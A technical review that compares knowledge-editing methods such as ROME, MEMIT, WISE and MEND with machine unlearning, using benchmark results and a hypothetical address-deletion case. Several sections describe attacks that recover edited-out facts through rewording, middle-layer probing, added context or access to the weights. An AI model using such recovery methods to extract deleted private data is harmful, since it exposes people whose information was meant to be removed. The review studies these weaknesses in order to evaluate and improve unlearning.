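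The two main comparisons used six editors:

- ROME looks for the layer that seems to store a fact about a subject and makes a rank-1 change to a weight matrix there.
- MEMIT extends ROME to many facts at once.
- AlphaEdit adds a constraint to MEMIT, so that the change has almost no effect on the layer's output for a large sample of other facts.
- GRACE keeps a codebook of edits and replaces a layer's output when an input is close enough to a stored one.
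- WISE edits a copy of some of the weights, called a side memory, and uses it only for questions that seem to concern an edit.
- IKE puts examples of the edit in the prompt.

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit overwrite weights. GRACE, WISE and IKE keep the original weights and store the edits separately, so anyone with the model's files could remove the edits and get the old answers back.

### Trials with 20 to 80 facts

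Li and colleagues used two datasets. The first has 217 questions about authors and world facts, which the models had learned in their original training. The second, PISTOL, has 400 questions about invented sales and employment contracts, which the models learned by fine-tuning. In the main experiments, the forget set was 40 of the factual questions or 20 of the contract questions.

The score is the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. Before unlearning, Llama2-7B scored 0.82 on the factual questions and 1.00 on the contracts. A good method should lower the score on the forget set and leave it unchanged on the retain set.

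The comparison includes gradient ascent and three other unlearning methods. Gradient difference adds training on the retain set to gradient ascent, and KL minimisation adds a penalty for changing the model's predictions on that set. Preference optimisation trains the model to answer "I don't know" to the forget-set questions and also trains it on the retain set. Each cell below gives Llama2-7B's score on the forget set, then on the retain set.

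| Method | Factual questions | Contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.16 / 0.69 |
| Gradient difference | 0.30 / 0.62 | 0.25 / 0.80 |
| KL minimisation | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.82 / 0.98 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.36 / 0.45 | 0.18 / 0.86 |
| ROME | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.65 / 0.82 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.68 / 0.94 |
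| AlphaEdit | 0.08 / 0.69 | 0.05 / 0.25 |

On the factual questions, AlphaEdit best balanced forgetting and preservation, while WISE preserved more but forgot less. When Li and colleagues reworded the forgotten questions, AlphaEdit's score rose from 0.08 to 0.14 and WISE's from 0.28 to 0.46, so some of the old answers came back.

The ranking reversed on the contract questions. AlphaEdit lost three quarters of the answers it should have kept, while gradient difference and preference optimisation kept at least 80%. Li and colleagues suggest that models may store pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge differently. A simpler explanation is that the contract questions resemble one another, so a refusal learned for some of them spreads to the rest. Results with 40 forgotten contract questions support this. AlphaEdit scored 0.01 on the other contract questions but 0.73 on the factual ones, so Llama2-7B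 had stopped answering questions about contracts without losing its general knowledge. Preference optimisation, which also teaches refusals, had the same two scores, while gradient difference, which doesn't, scored 0.80 and 0.77.

The paper's results don't support its conclusion that WISE and AlphaEdit "consistently perform well across all settings". On Mistral-7B, WISE cut the score on retained factual questions from about 0.86 to 0.13, and AlphaEdit scored only 0.12 on retained contracts. On the newer Llama3.1-8B, AlphaEdit left a score of 0.52 on the factual questions it was meant to remove, though gradient difference did far worse, at 0.97. The number of facts also matters. With 60 factual questions to forget on Llama2-7B, gradient difference scored 0.07 on those questions and 0.71 on the retained ones, slightly better than AlphaEdit's 0.09 and 0.67. In the editors' favour, they worked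 without the retain set, which gradient difference requires.

The factual dataset also can't test the removal of training data. One fact to forget is that Jane Austen wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. A model retrained without that question and answer could still name her, because the fact appears on many other pages, so suppressing the name makes the model less like a retrained one. The contracts could have provided a proper test, because fine-tuning a fresh model on the other 380 questions would have taken little compute, but none of the reported scores uses such a model.

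The scores also don't show how probable the old answers remained. The paper reports a probability, but it seems to reflect a model's confidence in whatever it writes, because the model that MEMIT had ruined has the highest value on the forgotten factual questions, 0.82.

### Merged questions and self-written refusals

ROME and MEMIT ruined the model because the weight changes from many edits added up. Li and colleagues avoided this by making fewer edits. They joined several questions the model should forget into one long question and paired it with a single "I don't know". This works only for refusals, because in ordinary corrections each question needs its own answer.

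They tested query merging on 80 factual questions and calculated a combined score by adding the retain score to 1 minus the forget score. A perfect result is 2, and a model that forgets nothing or loses everything gets about 1. With five questions merged into each edit, for 16 edits in all, ROME scored 1.622 and MEMIT 1.632. AlphaEdit scored 1.636 without merging, gradient difference 1.596 and preference optimisation 1.123. Larger groups did worse, probably because a longer combined question is harder to edit.

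The wording of the refusal also matters. When the target was a stock "I don't know" sentence, the model edited with AlphaEdit answered the question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with "204 years ago." The word-overlap score counts this as forgetting, but no user would want such an answer. Li and colleagues therefore had the model write its own refusal to each question before the edit. In the prompt, they gave three examples and told the model to mention the people or things in the question. After this change, the edited model's answer was an apology for being unable to provide information about the book.

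Twenty people rated the answers on a five-point scale. Self-written refusals raised ratings of relevance to the question by 0.39 points for WISE and 0.23 for AlphaEdit. They raised trustworthiness ratings by 0.13 for AlphaEdit but lowered them by 0.23 for WISE. The refusals also made forgetting carry over better to reworded questions. Li and colleagues presented the work, with the same main results, at the AAAI conference in 2026.

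### A comparison with a retrained model

Hossain and Kagal ran their experiments on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, such as which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. They edited Llama-2-7B to forget 10% of the questions, or 400. Because these authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from TOFU's fine-tuning data, so a model fine-tuned on only the other 90% of the questions is a good stand-in for a retrained model.

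Forget quality, one of TOFU's two summary scores, measures how closely the unlearned model matches the retrained one on the forgotten questions. For each question, TOFU calculates a truth ratio, which compares the probabilities the model gives to correct and incorrect answers. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the largest gap between the two models' cumulative distributions of these ratios. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. The usual pass mark is 0.05. With 400 questions per model, a pass means the largest gap is below about 10 percentage points.

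Model utility measures what the model can still do. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores: the probability of the correct answer, the truth ratio and the overlap in wording, each for retained authors, real authors and world facts. The harmonic mean is close to zero if any score is, so preserving other abilities can't make up for ruining one.

| Method | Target | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
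| Retraining | None | 1 | 0.614 |
| ROME | "dummy" | 0.121 | 0.153 |
| IKE | "dummy" | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.338 |
| IKE | Wrong answer | 0.249 | 0.473 |
| IKE | Avoidant answer | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.452 |
| WISE | "dummy" | 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.610 |
| WISE | Wrong answer | 9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.603 |
| WISE | Avoidant answer | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.612 |
| Gradient difference | None | 1 × 10⁻²⁵ | 0.589 |
| Preference optimisation | "I don't know" | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.538 |

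Only ROME with the target "dummy" and IKE with wrong answers passed. With the longer targets, ROME produced gibberish, and Hossain and Kagal could not calculate its summary scores.

ROME's pass shows a weakness in the test. When asked about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the edited model wrote "dummy dummy dummy" over and over, so a single question would distinguish it from the retrained model. The truth ratio doesn't detect this because it compares correct answers with incorrect ones and doesn't measure how improbable both have become. The edit also badly damaged answers about the retained authors, whose overlap with the correct wording was 0.089, compared with 0.976 for the retrained model.

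IKE's result looks better, but IKE never changes the weights. For each question, it finds similar examples in a stored collection and puts them before the question for the model to imitate. Some examples give the new answer, some reword the question, and some show that a related fact should stay the same. Without these examples, the model gives its original answer, so IKE can control what users of a hosted service see, but it can't help once others have the weights. IKE has drawbacks even in a hosted service. The overlap on retained authors was only 0.290, and the model sometimes copied text from the examples into its answer.

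The WISE figures are weak evidence about WISE's design because, as Hossain and Kagal explain, the implementation they used does not apply edits when the model generates text. The model therefore kept writing the original answers, but WISE still scored 88% on the usual editing test with the avoidant target. This is an extreme case of the gap that Yang and colleagues found between that test and free generation. Li and colleagues did get WISE to suppress answers using the same software library, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

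Hossain and Kagal's results also show why a lower score on forgotten questions isn't always better. The retrained model's answers about authors it had never seen still contained 41% of the correct words, presumably because many of those words can be guessed from the question. Gradient difference reduced that share to 0.2% and lowered the probability of the correct answers to about 10⁻³¹, compared with 0.148 for the retrained model. A probability so far below the retrained model's is itself a trace of the forgotten data.

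### Recovering facts after an edit

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) showed early on, in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, that facts can remain in a model after being edited out. They used editors such as ROME to delete single facts from GPT-J and then tried to recover each one within 20 guesses. With access to the model's internal activations, they recovered 38% of the facts, because traces of the old answer remained in the middle layers. Without that access, they recovered 29% by rewording the question automatically and sampling many answers. Twenty guesses will sometimes include the right answer by luck, especially when the answer is a country, as in their example.

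Also suppressing the old answer in the middle layers reduced the attack's success rate from 38% to 2.4%. The improvement was smaller against attacks the defence wasn't designed for. Adding reworded questions to the edit didn't stop the rewording attack unless the edit was strong enough to damage other knowledge.

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test that does include MEND. It calls an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when the prompt contains certain extra context. On Llama-3-8B with CounterFact facts, MEND's edits succeeded at least 98% of the time without the extra context, but with it the old answer returned in about 34% to 35% of cases, depending on the type of context. Across two models and two datasets, this rate ranged from 31% to 60% for MEND. AlphaEdit's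 rate was higher than MEND's in several of the tests, reaching as high as 73%.

Xie and colleagues kept a prompt only if it had already made a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND return to its old answer, so these percentages measure performance on known hard cases, not how often edits fail in general. MEND's rate also depends partly on how many of those cases came from MEND. They didn't use AlphaEdit to select prompts, so its high rate is better evidence that the problem extends to other editors.

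A more basic difficulty in interpreting the result is that every extra context also mentions the old answer. One repeats "Apple" ten times before the prompt about Tim Cook's employer, and a model that had learned nothing about Tim Cook might well continue with "Apple" too. Xie and colleagues traced much of the effect to particular attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between positions in a text. Switching off the most active ones in the ROME-edited Llama-3-8B cut the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36%. Those heads may be retrieving the old fact from the weights or copying a name from the prompt. Running the same prompts on a model that never learned the fact would help to distinguish the two explanations.

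Unlearning by gradient ascent has the same problem. Xie and colleagues also applied this method to a model with 3 billion parameters and searched for prompts that would undo the forgetting. They found such prompts for 26 of the 50 topics they tried.

With ZeroUnlearn, Lin and colleagues try to remove a fact's internal trace along with the answer. Suppose a layer's output for a forgotten fact is the vector m. ZeroUnlearn multiplies the layer's weight matrix by a projection that deletes the component along m, so the new matrix can't produce any output in that direction. If m were (1, 0), the first entry of every output would become zero. The researchers choose the rest of the change so that questions about forgotten facts lead to the end-of-text marker and other outputs stay as close as possible to the originals.

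Forgetting 50 facts this way deletes at most 50 of the roughly 3,000 directions available in Lin and colleagues' smallest model. Forgetting 1,000 could delete a third of them, so for large batches they switch to a variant that uses gradient descent to find a change to add to the weights. With 1,000 CounterFact facts on Llama-3.2-3B, this variant cut the average probability of the old answers from 22.1% to zero on the original questions, and to 5.1% on paraphrases. AlphaEdit cut it to 1.4% and 10.2%, respectively, and MEMIT cut it to 13.8% on the original questions.

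The paper calls this complete erasure, but on zsRE the same variant only lowered the probability from 33.8% to 25.3%. On CounterFact, accuracy on neighbouring facts also fell from 20.6% to 12.4%. When Lin and colleagues plotted one layer's outputs in two dimensions, the outputs after MEMIT and AlphaEdit largely overlapped with the originals, while those after ZeroUnlearn formed a separate cluster. This is reasonable evidence that the other editors leave much of the internal representation unchanged. However, there is no reason to expect a retrained model to form such a cluster, so the cluster could even help someone identify which questions the developer had tried to remove.

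### A hypernetwork trained to suppress concepts

In *UnHype*, Wójcik, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained a hypernetwork that prevents two text-to-image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, from drawing chosen concepts. The hypernetwork takes a numerical summary of the user's prompt and returns a low-rank change to some of the image model's weight matrices. If the prompt asks for a forbidden concept, the change steers the image towards something else, such as a forest instead of a cat. For any other prompt, the change should be close to zero.

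One way to train such a network would be to give it a finished weight change for every concept, but someone would first have to compute them all. UnHype instead trains the hypernetwork H to imitate the path that gradient descent would take. Its inputs are a concept c and a step number s, and training makes the difference between successive outputs match one gradient step on the unlearning loss L:

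H(c, s + 1) − H(c, s) ≈ −η∇L,

where η is the step size. A second loss penalises any change for concepts that the generator should keep. This is much like the combination of an edit loss and a locality loss in MEND. The main difference is that MEND starts from the gradient on a correction, whereas UnHype needs only the prompt once training is over.

Wójcik and colleagues removed aeroplanes, ships and birds from Stable Diffusion in separate tests. A classifier recognised the target in 98.1% of the original model's images and 6.6% of the edited model's. For synonyms of the target, the figure after editing was 7.7%. Accuracy on other objects fell from 98.7% to 96.2%. A single hypernetwork also suppressed 100 celebrities at once. They remained recognisable in 0.5% of images, compared with 86% for 100 celebrities the model was supposed to keep. In a test on nudity, prompts designed to get around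 the suppression succeeded at most 1.05% of the time.

However, UnHype never changes the generator's weights. It creates a new adjustment for each prompt, so anyone with the files could run the generator without UnHype. The attacks in the paper changed only the prompts, so they didn't test what happens when UnHype is removed. The method also doesn't remove particular training images, since a developer specifies a concept rather than a forget set. Still, UnHype is good evidence that a hypernetwork can learn to suppress many concepts at once.

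### What carries over to MEND

Hossain and Kagal mention MEND only as related work, and Li and colleagues did not test it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, groups MEND with ROME and MEMIT as methods that suppress facts in a model's behaviour, but the evidence it cites that traces of the facts survive comes from ROME and MEMIT. Xie and colleagues tested MEND, using false facts rather than refusals as the new answers.

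The same basic method should work with MEND. MEND accepts any text as the new answer, so its equations don't have to change for refusals, and unlike MEMIT, it doesn't need a named subject. The developer would probably have to retrain the hypernetwork with refusals as targets. The training for Anna Berg's request should also include questions about other people's addresses, to keep the refusals from spreading as AlphaEdit's did across the contracts.

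The other editors' scores don't apply to MEND. AlphaEdit's 0.08 and 0.69 depend partly on a constraint that MEND lacks, while WISE, GRACE and IKE avoid some of the damage by keeping the original weights. MEND's failures after many edits suggest that it would struggle with TOFU's 400 questions. Query merging might help by reducing the number of edits, but MEND would have to handle long combined questions unlike those in its usual training.

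The evidence on recovery is more relevant, because nothing in MEND's training penalises traces of the old answer in the middle layers. A developer could add such a penalty when training the hypernetwork, following the defence that Patil and colleagues tried. TOFU would be a good benchmark for testing this, because it already has the retrained model that most editing experiments lack.

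## Which criteria decide the comparison

The same model can succeed as an edit and fail as unlearning because editing measures compare it with the requested answer or the original model, while most unlearning tests compare it with a model that never saw the forget set. A plain MEND edit can do well on the editing measures, but it has no unlearning certificate, and the two most obvious ways to fix this would take a lot of computation and be incomplete.

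### Eight criteria

| Criterion | What it compares | Access it needs | Feasible for a large language model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | The model's answers with the requested answer | Prompts and answers | Yes |
| Locality | Outputs on unrelated inputs before and after the change | Outputs of both models | Yes, for a sample of inputs |
| Closeness to a retrained model | The unlearned model with models trained without the forget set | At least one retrained model | Often for fine-tuning data, rarely for pretraining data |
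| Certificate's ε | The distribution of unlearned models with that of a procedure without the forget set | The algorithm, its settings and a proof | Only with noise that would probably ruin the model |
| Membership leakage | Outputs on forgotten examples with outputs on unseen ones | Outputs, and many repeated runs for a bound on ε | Simple attacks yes, bounds on ε only for small models |
| Recoverability | The old answer with what an attacker can extract | Prompts, or the weights for stronger attacks | Yes, but only for attacks that someone tries |
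| Retained ability | Scores on general tasks before and after the change | Outputs | Yes |
| Cost | Time, compute and storage with those of retraining | Records of the runs | Yes, though the cost of retraining is often an estimate |

Editing papers usually report the criteria that need only the original model and the edited one. These are also the cheapest to compute.

Xu and colleagues argue that such criteria should be separate requirements, with limits set before the test. A model passes only if the target has little remaining influence, the model keeps enough of its ability, and little else has changed. An average can hide a failure on one of these. In a TOFU comparison they discuss, gradient difference strongly suppressed the forgotten answers but lost points for privacy because the resulting model had moved away from the retrained reference. Leaving privacy out of the average reversed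 the ranking in favour of gradient difference.

### Why matching outputs is weaker than matching weights

A model's outputs follow from its weights, so if no test can distinguish two models by their weights, none can distinguish them by their outputs. But models with indistinguishable outputs can still have weights that a test can tell apart.

A simple model has two weights, a and b, and outputs abx for an input x. If a = 14 and b = 0, every output is 0, just as it is in a second model where both weights are 0. But anyone who reads the weights will find Anna Berg's old house number, 14, only in the first model. Further training also separates them. If someone trains both models to output 14 for x = 1, using squared error as the loss, the first model's gradient for b is 2 × (0 − 14) × 14 = −392, so even a tiny step starts to restore the answer. In the second model, both gradients are 0, so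 the weights don't change.

Researchers usually compare models' outputs because comparing distributions over millions of weights is difficult. *Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called KLoM, the KL divergence of margins. A margin measures how strongly an image classifier favours the correct label. The paper's experiments used 100 unlearned models and 100 retrained ones, and compared the two distributions of margins for each image. A KLoM of zero means the distributions match. A classifier that guesses at random passes a membership test because it treats forgotten and unseen images alike, but it fails the KLoM test because retrained models don't guess at random.

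KLoM compares models one input at a time, so it is a weaker test than comparing whole models. Suppose retrained models get two images either both right or both wrong, with equal odds, while unlearned models always get exactly one right, with either image equally likely. The results for each image alone are the same in both groups, so the difference appears only when the two images are considered together.

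Georgiev and colleagues developed KLoM alongside datamodel matching, an unlearning method that addresses what they call the missing targets problem. With gradient ascent, the developer should stop when the loss on a forgotten example matches that of a model retrained without it, but doesn't know what that loss would be. For some examples, the loss should hardly rise at all. In a plain-language account of the work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of a *Harry Potter* sentence about making telephone calls and shouting, which is ordinary enough that a model could produce something like it without being trained on the book.

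A datamodel predicts what the model would output if it were retrained without the forgotten examples. It estimates how much each training example contributes to the output on a given input and assumes that these contributions can be summed. If the margin on an image is 4.0 and three forgotten examples contributed 1.5, 0.7 and −0.2, the predicted margin after retraining is 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0.

The simplest way to use this prediction is to subtract the contributions from the model's output and leave the weights alone. Georgiev and colleagues found that the corrected outputs closely matched those of retrained models for almost all inputs. Matching outputs are therefore weak evidence of removal, because the original model is still intact. They give privacy as one reason to change the weights too. They also note that the correction needs new contributions for every new input and that a developer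 may want to share the model.

Datamodel matching fine-tunes the model to reproduce the predicted outputs of a retrained model on the forget set and a small part of the retain set. When the targets came from actual retrained models, this took less than 5% of the compute for full retraining, while retraining needed more than 60% of that compute to do as well on the forget set. Predicted targets worked nearly as well as real ones, although the outputs were still inaccurate for some retained images.

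These figures exclude the compute needed to estimate the datamodels. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, Georgiev and colleagues estimated them from between 1,000 and 40,000 retrained networks. A faster approximation, TRAK, used a thousandth of the compute but gave worse unlearning. Retraining that many networks may be acceptable for a small image classifier that will receive many requests. For a large language model, even 1,000 training runs are infeasible, so any use there would depend on approximations. The method also lacks a certificate, because it controls outputs on chosen inputs and starts from weights trained on the forgotten data.

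### Why a plain MEND edit carries no certificate

This argument is a deduction from the definitions, not a published theorem. Suppose a developer uses MEND to edit a model so that it refuses to give Anna Berg's address.

1. The edit depends on the data to be forgotten. The question about her address passes through weights that the web page helped to shape, and this produces the vectors from which MEND computes the edit. Dependence alone doesn't rule out a certificate, since a Newton step also uses the forget set. But the reference procedure sees only the retain set, so a proof must show that noise hides whatever difference remains.
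2. MEND adds no noise. With the same weights, editor and correction, it always returns the same result. The only randomness comes from the original training.
3. No bound links the result to a model that never saw the page. The proof for a Newton step limits the gradient that remains afterwards. MEND's training losses instead reward the new answer and closeness to the original model.

MEND changes only the weight matrices that the developer selected, while a certificate covers every weight. However good the hypernetwork is, the unedited layers remain exactly as far from those of a retrained model as they were before the edit. If someone could tell from an early layer that the model had trained on the page, and MEND didn't edit that layer, they could still tell after the edit.

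Training the original model with differential privacy could provide a guarantee, but the model would then have it before any edit. Without such a guarantee, the right entry for a MEND edit's ε is "none", not a large number. That entry means nobody has ruled out recovering the page, but it doesn't prove that recovery is possible.

### Adding noise to an edit

A developer could try to certify an edited model by adding random noise to its weights. The amount of noise needed depends on how far the edited weights might be from the retrained weights. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal, 2026) shows that many methods overestimate this distance because they take their estimate from differential privacy, which considers the worst possible dataset. Unlearning only has to make the result resemble retraining on the same retain set.

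Suppose three numbers between 0 and 100 remain after a deletion, and the published result is a median. If the retained numbers are 49, 50 and 51, their median is 50, and one extra number could have moved it by at most 0.5. If they are 0, 100 and 100, an extra 0 would move the median from 100 to 50. Differential privacy has to allow for a shift of 50 in both cases. An unlearning method can allow for a shift of only 0.5 in the first case, so it can add a hundredth as much noise as differential privacy.

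For MEND, however, nobody has a bound on the relevant distance. Estimating it would require retrained models, and an estimate would give only a conditional certificate, as in Dolgova and Stich's experiments.

Even a known distance would be hard to hide. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the standard formula for adding all the noise at once requires noise in each weight of about 4.8 times the distance. The full noise vector would be about 48,000 times as long as the distance for one matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, and about 500,000 times as long for 11 billion weights. The noise can't be limited to the edited matrices, because the others also contain traces of the data. This much noise would probably destroy the edit along with everything else, and repairing the model would take further training on the retain set.

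The developer could avoid estimating the distance by clipping the weights to a fixed length before adding noise. This would give a valid certificate, but the certificate would be just as valid without the MEND edit, and the noise would erase the edit's effect on the model's answers.

### Training an editor towards retrained models

The other repair would be to train the hypernetwork on forget sets, each paired with the outputs of a model retrained without that set. The loss would penalise any difference from those outputs.

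*Learning to Forget using Hypernetworks* (Lara Rangel, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024) presents a related method, HyperForget, and describes it as the first use of hypernetworks for unlearning. Its hypernetwork is a diffusion model that generates the weights of a small classifier from noise, as other diffusion models generate images. The developer specifies a high loss for the classes to forget and a low loss for the rest. For the full set of MNIST digits, the hypernetwork was trained on 3.7 million saved checkpoints of a classifier with seven hidden units. Retrained models were used only for comparison, not as the training target.

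The generated classifiers never labelled a forgotten digit correctly. After forgetting the digit 2, one version of the method scored 90.7% on the other digits and another scored 73.7%. Retraining scored 91.9%. On images of the forgotten 2, the better version agreed with the retrained classifier 55% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two retrained classifiers agree.

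Lara Rangel and colleagues also acknowledge that the hypernetwork keeps the knowledge that the classifier loses, so the method is unsuitable for strict privacy. The same concern applies to MEND. If the editor's training records included Anna Berg's page, or the original model's answers about it, someone deleting the page from the language model would need to check the editor too.

Some unlearning methods for language models use a teacher model that was not trained on the forgotten data. Lizzo and Heck describe one, Knowledge Gap Alignment, which trains the model to respond to the forget set as a teacher responds to unfamiliar data. They note that such methods usually need extra teacher models and outside data, which makes them resource-intensive at scale. An editor would need examples from many forget sets, and therefore many retrained models, before it could handle a new request.

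A model's training history might also matter. Yu and colleagues found that the same unlearning steps could shift probability towards paraphrases of the forgotten response in one model and towards different responses in another, depending only on the order of their training. An editor might therefore need training on the model it will change, as MEND already does.

Even a very successful editor of this kind would have no certificate. If it came close enough to retraining on all of 1,000 test requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, which is 300 times a δ of 0.00001. That figure also assumes that future requests resemble the test requests, whereas a certificate covers every forget set. The two repairs make more sense together, because an editor that comes closer to retraining leaves a smaller distance for noise to mask, but someone would still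 have to prove an upper bound on that distance.

### A refusal can reveal the deletion

If the requested answer is "I don't know", a model that refuses every question about Anna Berg's address has an edit success of 100%. But a user may also be able to infer from the consistent refusals that someone asked for her data to be removed.

Suppose a retrained model would refuse such a question half the time and otherwise make up a street. If its answers to ten wordings were independent, it would refuse all ten about once in 1,000 attempts. The edited model refuses all ten every time. With δ = 0, that difference alone would rule out any ε below about 6.9.

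Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, measured this effect on TOFU. They built a comparison set by taking questions about the forgotten authors and substituting invented authors who weren't in the training data. Their very simple refusal detector checked whether an answer began with a word such as "I" or "I'm" and counted negations.

For models trained to prefer "I don't know" to the forgotten answers, the detector's AUC was 0.61 with 1 billion parameters, 0.73 with 3 billion and 0.88 with 8 billion. For retrained models it was about 0.5, no better than chance. An outsider can run this test without the model's weights or probabilities. They may learn who was in the forget set, which can itself be sensitive, though they won't learn the deleted answer.

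The developer could hide the signal by making the model refuse address questions about all private individuals, but this would reduce locality if the original model answered some of those questions. Li and colleagues' editing target doesn't allow such a change, because it requires the original output for everything except the chosen questions. Good locality can therefore make a deletion easier to detect.

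### Eleven methods on four axes

The same study tested eleven unlearning methods on TOFU and on MUSE, a benchmark built from news articles and books. MEND was not among them. Tiwary and colleagues scored each method on four axes, with 1 as the best result:

- Forget performance is the share of key words in the correct answer that the model no longer produces, leaving out words already in the question.
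- Retain performance is the share of such words that it still produces for retained questions.
- Leakage measures how well an outsider can distinguish answers about forgotten authors from answers about invented ones. A score of 1 means no better than chance.
- Auditability measures whether the provider, who has both the original and the unlearned model, can show that the requested data changed. For each answer, the provider computes how much its probability fell and checks whether the falls separate the forget set from the retain set.

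These are some of the results for a model with 3 billion parameters that had to forget 10% of TOFU:

| Method | Forget | Retain | Leakage | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.93 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Cross-entropy unlearning | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
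| Average of all eleven | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Tiwary and colleagues conclude that no method satisfies all four axes. The conclusion fits these results, but it depends on the size of the forget set and the score required on each axis. When the same model had to forget only 1% of TOFU, the SatImp method scored 0.97, 0.86, 0.95 and 1.00 on the four axes, which many developers would accept.

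Auditability is also weaker evidence than its name suggests. It shows that the provider changed how the model handles the requested answers, but not that the model is now closer to a retrained one. A MEND edit that made the old address very improbable could also score well.

The proposed remedy has two stages. Tiwary and colleagues apply GapWiden only to methods with low auditability. It trains the unlearned model until the log-probability of each forgotten answer has fallen by an average of at least 6 per token. A fall of 6 makes a token about 400 times less likely. GapWiden raises auditability almost by definition, because it optimises the quantity that the audit measures.

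Before users see an answer, GapVeil has the original model draft one and compares the draft's probability under the original and unlearned models. If the probability is much lower under the unlearned model, GapVeil rejects the draft and has the original model try again without the rejected words. After three more attempts, it returns the draft with the lowest score, even if none has passed.

With both stages, the averages for the 3-billion-parameter model rose to 0.90, 0.72, 1.00 and 1.00. On the news part of MUSE, however, retain performance fell from 0.57 to 0.38, because the forgotten and retained articles shared so much wording that the system rejected correct answers.

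The larger problem is that every answer comes from the original model, which still holds the data. The provider has to keep that model running, so the remedy controls what users see but doesn't delete the data from the model. Tiwary and colleagues warn that someone with access to the weights could use the deliberately widened gap to extract the data that people had asked to have deleted. They therefore assume that the weights stay secret, and say that using the method on open-weight models would carry severe privacy risks.

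The word-based forget score can also miss a fact that is reworded. One question was whether an author's books had educational uses. The original model answered that several academic courses used them as key resources. With the remedy, the system answered that institutions around the world used them as textbooks. A model trained without any information about the author might also have answered yes, but the example is hardly evidence of forgetting.

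### One model, different verdicts

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a developer uses MEND to make a language model refuse questions about the home addresses of 20 people, including Anna Berg. The test has ten differently worded questions per person, 200 in total. The developer also has a model retrained without the pages that listed the addresses.

| Criterion | Edited model | Retrained model | Verdict on the edit |
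|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | Refuses 96% of the questions | Refuses 30% | Pass |
| Locality | 99% of unrelated answers unchanged | 90% unchanged | Pass |
| Closeness to a retrained model | KL divergence of 1.65 in refusals | 0 | Fail |
| Certificate's ε | None | 0 | Fail |
| Membership leakage | An outsider guesses correctly 83% of the time | 50% | Fail |
| Recoverability | 7 of 20 addresses, using the weights | 0 of 20 | Fail |
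| Retained ability | 61.6%, from 62.0% before the edit | 61.9% | Pass |
| Cost | One processor for a day | 500 processors for a month | Pass |

The edited model's high edit success causes two of its failures. First, it is easy to tell apart from a retrained model, because it refuses 96% of the questions where the retrained model refuses 30%. Second, its refusals can show an outsider whose data was deleted. If the edited model also refuses 30% of questions about invented people, an outsider who takes every refusal as a sign of deletion will be right 96% of the time for the 20 deleted people and 70% for the invented ones, or 83% on average.

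Retraining removes the pages perfectly, but the retrained model does worse than the edited one on edit success, locality and compute. Its edit success is lower because nobody trained it to refuse, and its locality is lower because the randomness of training changed some of its unrelated answers. An editing benchmark would rank it below the edited model, even though an attacker can still extract seven addresses from the edited model.

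A chatbot company that wants to stop strangers from obtaining the addresses could reasonably choose the edit, after testing whether the model writes the refusals properly in free generation. If the company has promised to remove the pages' influence, the edit doesn't do that. If the people who made the requests also want to keep them private, the leakage result matters even if the model never outputs the addresses.

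The verdict on the same model can also change if the company publishes its weights. Suppose attackers can recover 7 of the 20 addresses with the weights, but only 1 by sending prompts. The company might accept the risk of exposing one address while it keeps the weights secret. If it later publishes them, attackers can recover 7, and anyone who downloads the model can keep trying new attacks.
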